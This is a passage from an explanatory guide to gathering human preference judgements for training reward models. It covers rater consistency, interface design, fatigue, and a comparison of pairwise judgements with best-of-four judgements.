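A low agreement rate can also come from judges who each answer consistently but disagree with one another. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, of 82 people, each person's more frequent choice made up at least 99% of their answers to the easy cases and 86% to 88% of their answers to the controversial ones. In one controversial case, the answers from all participants split 53% to 47%. If everyone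 had been equally undecided about that case, a person's more frequent choice would have made up only about 60% of their answers, but it made up 86%. Most people therefore had a fairly firm view of the case, and their views differed.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a similar result for text. Annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for meaning. Yet when they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. One point is a generous margin on this scale, but random ratings would often have differed by more.

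Both of these studies changed the order of the options when they repeated a question. If the answers match, this rules out both random clicking and choosing by position. If they don't, the developer can't tell which one caused the mismatch, so it is better to repeat some questions in the old order and some in a new one. Different judges should also see different orders, because two judges who always click the first option will agree perfectly if they see the same order.

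The dropped-loser check needs plain repeats for comparison, like the earlier test that swaps one option for another. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a judge picks letter A from the four letters 58% of the time, and 63% of the time once D is removed. A should therefore win slightly more often when a loser is removed. If A wins less often without D than in plain repeats, D was probably acting as a decoy that helped A.

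Noise also produces cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle in one trio out of four. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores for letters A, B and C still does so 17% of the time. The direction is more telling. Whatever the scores, the formula makes the two possible cycles equally likely:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

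If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A much more often than they show the reverse cycle, they are probably attending to different qualities in different pairs. A developer can see this only by asking about each pair separately, because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

The simplest check is to include questions with a known answer. Boerstler and colleagues included patients described as losing years of life from the transplant, and discarded any session in which someone gave such a patient the kidney. For the tenant's question, one of the four letters could be an unrelated text, such as a recipe. Passing this check shows that the judge was paying attention, but not that the judge can spot a wrong statute.

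Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each judge's questions, with at least 20 other questions before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per judge. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. But 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. A judge who repeats 70% of picks in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%, so the check will find little besides random clicking. It works better with sets of four than with pairs, because someone clicking at random should match only about 5 of 20 earlier picks with sets of four, compared with 10 with pairs.

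### Answers without a preference behind them

Some judges give inconsistent answers because they have no preference to report. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions at different times gave effectively random replies. Someone with a constructed preference does weigh real considerations, but only the ones that come to mind at that moment, so the answer can change with the day or the wording of the question.

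Ghafouri and colleagues argue that non-attitudes and constructed preferences are both common in RLHF data, especially in judgements about values. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100, they found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preferences, a person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

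These proportions describe only cases the researchers had already selected for inconsistency. The researchers also inferred the type from the content of the exchange and didn't ask anyone what they had been thinking, so someone careless with the slider would look much the same as someone with no opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts, but this figure should be read with caution. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 prompts. That is 11% of 150, so the 18.6% must rest on a smaller set of prompts or a different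 count. Drawing only from the less consistent half also flipped the verdict for 11 prompts, since any change of raters can flip a close vote.

The 13-point shift in average ratings is the gap between the consistent half of raters, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the inconsistent half. Dropping the inconsistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that. The raters never saw the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead called a rater inconsistent if their ratings varied widely among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much their ratings varied in general. But Li, Mire and colleagues had written the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who carefully distinguished a worried parent's question about self-harm from a request for instructions would therefore look inconsistent, while one who rated everything on the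 subject as very harmful would look reliable.

A more basic objection is also possible: an inconsistent judge may hold a real but weak preference. Someone who picks letter A over letter B three times out of four mildly prefers A, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this pattern into a modest score gap. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that the formula treats a weak preference the same way as random clicking by someone with no preference, or a choice that depends on wording or order.

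The objection seems mostly right for training a reward model. As with near-ties, picks made without a preference do little harm unless judges are missing a real difference or the wording sways many of them in the same direction. Removing inconsistent people is a crude fix for either problem. In the harm data, it would remove the more permissive half of the raters, and a model trained on the rest would learn a stricter standard than the whole group held. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. It didn't help when Stiennon and colleagues left out labelers with poor agreement rates. It is safer to remove questions that nobody could have a view on, such as which of four greetings is best, and this also saves money.

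### More judges per question, or more questions?

A developer who can pay for 30,000 answers could ask 30,000 questions once or 10,000 questions three times. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the roughly 78% that the simple model used earlier predicts if the labelers make independent mistakes. Each additional labeler would add less. Under the model, even a perfect labeler would match a researcher only 84% of the time, because researchers sometimes disagree with each other.

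Gaining those five points triples the cost. In the same model, a single 2020 labeler gives the shared answer on a pair about 82% of the time. The table compares the information in three answers to one question with that in three answers to different questions, assuming the developer keeps the full vote count.

| How often an answer is right | One answer | Three answers, one question | Three answers, three questions |
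|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.32 bits | 0.65 bits | 0.96 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 0.084 bits | 0.087 bits |

New questions always provide more information than repeated ones, but the advantage nearly disappears when answers are very noisy. In practice, repeats can work better, because wrong labels can also interfere with training. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of error to the labels of handwritten digits. As the error grew, relabeling the same images became more valuable relative to labeling new ones. Stiennon and colleagues' decision to ask most questions only once looks sensible given how often the 2020 labelers agreed. The choice would have been less clear with the 2019 labelers, though repeats couldn't have removed a shared liking for copied sentences.

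More data doesn't always help, either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding carefully selected pairs kept improving it. The pairs weren't selected by majority vote, so this is a reason to be wary of unchecked data, but not a reason to use three labelers per question.

Majority voting also works better for pairs than for best-of-many feedback. Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, but three people choosing from four may each pick a different one. The model predicts that this would happen on about 17% of questions with the summary labelers of 2019. Soft labels avoid the problem because they keep every pick. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gaps between reward models' scores for answers were as large when people disagreed about the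 answers as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's label, so keeping the votes isn't enough unless the training method uses the disagreement.

The case for collecting repeated answers is strongest for the data used to test a reward model. If labels are right 82% of the time, a reward model that always found the shared answer would score 82%, and the developer couldn't tell whether the mistakes were the model's or the labelers'. The same model would score 91% against the majority answers of three labelers. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, so they could measure agreement without paying for every question twice.

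## Building the screen and the session

Developers often treat the labeling screen as an implementation detail. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that this is a mistake, because the screen affects both how good the feedback is and how quickly people can give it. (Shi also worked on the two interface experiments described below.)

### What to show together

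The prompt should stay in view while the labeler reads the answers. In the copying experiments, people looked back less often when looking took more effort, so a labeler who has to scroll up to reread the tenant's question may stop checking whether a letter answers it.

Four letters of 180 words fit side by side on a wide monitor but not on most laptops. If they don't fit, the screen can show them one at a time and then show them all again for the choice. Hu and colleagues found almost no order effect when every item reappeared before the choice, though their groups were small.

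All the answers should also appear at the same time. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a website where people ask two AI models for a program and vote on the results. The site shows neither program until both have finished running, because people might otherwise prefer the faster model.

If judges have to open an answer to read it, the software can record which answers they opened. Opening an answer doesn't prove that a judge read it, but the record lets the developer discard any pair in which the judge never opened the losing answer.

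### Large groups of short videos

With short videos, a screen can show far more than four options. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning judged clips of a simulated hopping robot. The robot was supposed to move to the right, and height decided between clips that were roughly tied.

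On the standard screen, the experts compared two clips at a time. The new screen arranged the clips in a circular chart, with similar movements close together. The experts picked two groups from the chart, watched them side by side and said which group was better. The software turned each verdict into pairwise comparisons. After half an hour of training, the experts spent 21 minutes using each screen to give feedback.

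The experts produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with the standard screen, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% on the standard screen. The robots trained on the group preferences also scored higher on average, but with only ten experts this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The 86.7% overstates the gain in information, because many of the pairs come from a single verdict. Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations in which each method supplied the same number of preferences. Robots trained on groups did worse than robots trained on separate pairs when the software chose the groups, but at least as well when a simulated user chose them. Groups therefore seem to help by producing many preferences quickly and by letting people choose useful comparisons.

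The experts rated the group screen as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The expert who scored highest in the whole experiment found the group screen more mentally demanding than comparing pairs.

Short videos probably suit large sets better than long texts do. Several clips can play at once, and a viewer can see within seconds that a robot has fallen over. Reading eight letters to the landlord at 240 words a minute would take six minutes, before any comparing. A viewer can also give similar clips the same rating when the only question is how far the robot moved, whereas one of two similar letters may cite the wrong statute.

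### Splitting long answers into claims

Comparing two long answers is slow partly because the judge has to find the passages that correspond. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed *DxHF*, a screen that uses language models to help with this. One model splits each sentence into short claims, keeping the original words as far as possible. Another scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the screen shows the less relevant ones in paler grey. Lines labelled with a keyword connect similar claims in the two answers. In two of the landlord letters, for example, a line labelled "deadline" might connect "Please return the deposit within 14 days" with "I expect payment in two weeks". The judge can still read the full texts.

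In the main experiment, 160 people each compared five pairs of chatbot answers with DxHF and five on a plain screen. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and people took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Among the 138 people who were not completely certain, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points.

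The five-point gain in accuracy means that DxHF doubled the information per comparison. By the formula used earlier for the information in a pick, a pair judged with 61.6% accuracy carries 0.039 bits, and one judged with 66.3% accuracy carries 0.078. DxHF would therefore yield more information per minute whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds. But the experiment used only ten different pairs, and the researchers had left out short answers, answers of very different lengths and topics that need specialist knowledge. A similar screen for four letters would also have to link six pairs of texts instead of one.

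The calculation also assumes that people agreed with the dataset more often because they understood the answers better. They might instead have followed the model's emphasis. If the model prints the sentence with the wrong statute in pale grey, many labelers will skim past it, and their mistake will become a bias in the reward model. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they kept the claims faithful to the original text and let people turn the feature off. They also quote a participant who warned that someone reading only the claims could miss the overall impression, and they consider the screen unsuitable for judging tone or style.

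A developer can test for steering by showing the same answers with and without the grey shading. Some answers should contain a known error in a claim that the model rates as unimportant. If labelers miss these errors more often with the shading, the shading is harmful, even if it raises agreement.

### Checking facts and running code

The same risk arises when an AI system checks facts for the judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and gave different groups different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence, and its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

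| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Search results and quotations helped people when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. For the letter that cites tenancy law, it is therefore safer to show the text of the statute without the AI's opinion of the letter.

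The other recent tests of such tools mostly involve AI judges. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers and put errors into one answer of each pair. A simple AI judge found the better answer 63% of the time on its own and 81% with web search. An AI judge with more detailed instructions improved only from 78% to 80%. People without tools were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie, but the researchers didn't test whether the tools would help them.

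For programs, the obvious tool is a button that runs the code. BigCodeArena lets people try out and edit both programs before voting. Zhuo and colleagues found that most AI judges became much more reliable when given the results of running the code, but the study didn't compare human votes made with and without those results. Running the code doesn't settle every comparison. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined the site's votes and concluded that code remains hard to judge because people also care about qualities such as readability and ease of maintenance.

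### Scoring first, then sorting

A judge can find the best of many answers in stages. InstructGPT's labelers first saw the prompt next to a single answer, which they scored from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. After rating every answer this way, they saw all of them on one page and sorted them into columns ordered from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged them to put answers of similar quality in the same column, then dropped these ties when it trained the reward model.

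This procedure makes the labeler look at every answer before comparing any, and the scores show whether the winner is any good. The comparison page is still necessary because the scores often leave a tie for first. If labelers spread their scores evenly over all seven points, at least two of four answers will tie for first 27% of the time. If they use only the top four points, this rises to 44%.

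However, the extra questions add up. OpenAI's published screenshot shows eight yes-or-no questions per answer, so nine answers would involve 72 questions before the ranking began. A developer who needs only the winner could ask the questions about the winner alone. This would also avoid any attraction effect from scoring answers before choosing.

### Shortlists and knockouts

A shortlist takes less work. The judge drops the two weakest of four letters, then compares the remaining two afresh. In the earlier example, letter A beats each of three equal rivals 80% of the time. It is picked as the best of four 57% of the time, but it is among the top two 86% of the time. If the judge takes a fresh look at the final pair, A wins 0.86 × 0.8, or 69% of the time. The gain will be smaller if the judge has already settled on a favourite.

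In a knockout, the judge or several judges compare options in pairs, and each loser drops out. Eight options need four comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the final, so seven in all. If the best option wins each comparison 80% of the time, it survives all three rounds with probability

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

Three independent votes per match raise the best option's chance of winning a match to 89.6% and the knockout to 72%, but require 21 judgements. The table compares this with other ways of choosing from the same eight options, again assuming that the seven rivals are equal to one another.

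| Method | Judgements | Options read | Best option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pick from all eight | 1 | 8 | 36% |
| Two picks from four, then a final pair | 3 | 10 | 46% |
| Knockout of pairs | 7 | 14 | 51% |
| Five picks from all eight, most votes wins | 5 | 40 | 55% |
| Knockout with three votes per match | 21 | 42 | 72% |

A knockout with three votes per match finds the best option far more often than five picks from the full set, with about the same number of options to read. But raters must read the prompt 21 times in total instead of five, so the knockout suits short prompts with long answers, such as the letters to the landlord, better than summaries of a long article.

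A knockout reliably identifies only the winner. Even with perfect judges and a random draw, there is a three in seven chance that the best option knocks out the second-best before the final. When that happens, the losing finalist is a weaker option, so a developer shouldn't assume the losing finalist is second best.

Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014) tested similar procedures in *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*. They had 111 people choose among 16 lotteries. Each lottery paid $25 if the computer drew one of the cards listed for it, so the best choice was the one most likely to pay.

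| Procedure | Found the best lottery | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 at once | 23% | 89 seconds |
| Four at a time, with the favourite carried forward | 25% | 124 seconds |
| Four sets of four, then a final among the winners | 36% | 142 seconds |

Carrying the favourite forward hardly helped, because people tended to stick with it. Being chosen before increased a lottery's appeal as much as adding ten percentage points to its chance of paying. In the final round of the four-set version, no lottery had that advantage over the others, because people had already chosen each of them once. The tendency to stick with a favourite is a reason to avoid screens that show each new letter next to the current favourite.

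The four-set version took longer than showing all 16 options at once, but by the information formula it still produced about 60% more information per second. People also found the best of all 16 more often than the 23% expected from two rounds at 48%, their success rate in an average set of four. This is probably because the best of all 16 lotteries was easier to recognize than the best of an ordinary set. A knockout of letters could likewise beat 51% if one letter stands out.

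About half the participants ranked the four-set version last. Of the 30 who did best with it, 73% preferred to see everything at once, so a developer shouldn't choose a format just by asking labelers which they like. But developers normally show fewer than sixteen options, and splitting up a set of four could help much less.

### Choosing the next pair from earlier answers

Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to decide which pair to show next. If letter A has beaten everything and letter D has lost to everything, comparing them would probably reveal nothing new. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested a method based on Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, prefers pairs with a high value of

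$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

This is largest, at 0.25, when the two options are equally likely to win, and falls to 0.09 when one has a 90% chance.

In simulated judgements of 100 items, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual method, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to do better, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer. However, 100 items form 4,950 possible pairs and four answers to one prompt form only six, so adaptive pairing is more useful for ranking a large pool, such as images or whole AI systems, than for choosing among a few answers.

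The simulated judges also never got tired. A method that selects close calls gives people the hardest comparisons, and many of these will be between near-copies. The software has to wait for each round of answers before choosing the next pairs, so labelers can't work through a list prepared in advance.

### Fatigue and practice

The quality of judgements can fall a lot over a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds during training to under nine.

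Fatigue is one possible reason for the fall in agreement, but haste doesn't explain its timing. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also checked whether students were labelling without paying attention, and found that the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence of inattention, because tweets in random order with the dataset's overall mix of labels would produce runs of about 1.6.

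The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labeled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. But later batches were also more spread out, partly because of tests and deadlines, so the study can't separate the effect of the gap from tiredness or a gradual change in standards.

Practice can have the opposite effect. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. By then, search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A tool that helps new labelers may therefore need to be removed later. Some of the improvement could have come from weaker participants leaving. The researchers also analysed only each person's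 first 28 judgements in these waves, which leaves out the end of long sessions, when people would be most tired.

These studies don't show how long someone can compare sets of long answers before the quality of their judgments drops. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite crowdsourcing research in which performance fell with longer sessions and more repetition, but their own data cover about ten weeks of work. In Chung and colleagues' survey experiment, six questions worked best, but the options in them were short.

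A developer can find the limit for a particular task by giving each labeler the questions in a different random order. Some labelers will then be fresh when they reach a given question and others will be tired, so the developer can see when in the session agreement starts to fall. If the answers are shuffled too, repeatedly picking the same place on the screen is a better sign that a labeler is not paying attention than a run of identical labels. A careful judge choosing among four answers will pick the same place five times in a row only about once in 256 tries, compared with once in 16 for pairs, where such a run is much weaker evidence.

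### Training and discussion

OpenAI tested candidates before they could label data for InstructGPT. Among other things, it measured how often they agreed with its researchers on how to rank answers and on which texts were sensitive, with a rough cutoff of 75% for each. This selects people who share the researchers' standards, including any mistaken ones.

Training can then show labelers how to apply the instructions to difficult cases. The Setswana students labeled 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements between rounds. Their agreement was excellent at first but didn't last, which suggests repeating the exercise throughout a project. Calibration items are useful for this: everyone judges the same few sets, then sees the reference answer and the reasons for it. For the landlord letters, one set could contain a polite letter with the wrong statute and a blunt one with the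 right statute, to show how much accuracy should count.

Labelers should discuss only questions that they have all finished. If they discuss a question before then, their answers are no longer independent, and high agreement may only mean that one person persuaded the rest.

Instructions also change during a project. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when they judged the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Each judgement should be stored with the version of the instructions the labeler was following, or a change in the instructions will look like inconsistency.

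### A pilot with pairs and sets of four

Before committing to a format, a developer can run a pilot that shows the same answers in pairs and in sets of four. The pilot could use 200 prompts from the real project, with four answers each. Six labelers judge each set of four, and two judge each of its six pairs. If nobody sees the same prompt twice, this takes 18 labelers, who each make 200 judgements. Half of them start with pairs and half with sets, so that practice and fatigue affect both formats equally. If the answers are as long as the landlord letters, each format takes about 62 hours of reading in total.

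| Measurement | How to compare the formats |
|---|---|
| Time | Median minutes per judgement, including rereading |
| Agreement | Chance-corrected, allowing for slightly lower scores on sets even from identical judges |
| Accuracy | Match with careful judges who have plenty of time, on a sample of prompts |
| Position | Share of picks for the first answer, against 50% for pairs and 25% for sets |
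| Fatigue | Change in agreement and speed from the start of a session to the end |
| Unread answers | Share of answers that the labeler never opened |
| Doubt | Share of ties and "I can't judge" replies |

Because both formats use the same answers, the developer can also measure whether sets of four make judges noisier. This means fitting one score per answer to all 3,600 judgements, with *λ*, the number that describes how closely choices follow the scores, fixed at 1 for pairs and free to vary for sets. For closely matched answers, sets of four then give more information per hour if

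$$1.5\,\lambda^2 > \frac{\text{time per set of four}}{\text{time per pair}}$$

If time depends only on the amount of reading, a set of four landlord letters takes 1.95 times as long as a pair, so *λ* would have to be at least 1.14. Judges would need to be more consistent with four letters than with two, which seems unlikely. With a 500-token post and 75-token summaries, a set of four takes 1.23 times as long as a pair, and a *λ* of 0.91 is enough. The developer should use measured times, because rereading may take longer than assumed here.

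If the result is close, the developer can collect more data, train a reward model on each format, and have careful judges compare the two models' top-ranked answers. Weaker preferences take more comparisons to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* targets a 90% chance of detecting a real preference. By the standard formula, that takes about 260 comparisons if judges prefer one model's choices 60% of the time, and about 1,050 if they prefer them 55% of the time. If the difference is still too small to detect, the developer can use the cheaper format.
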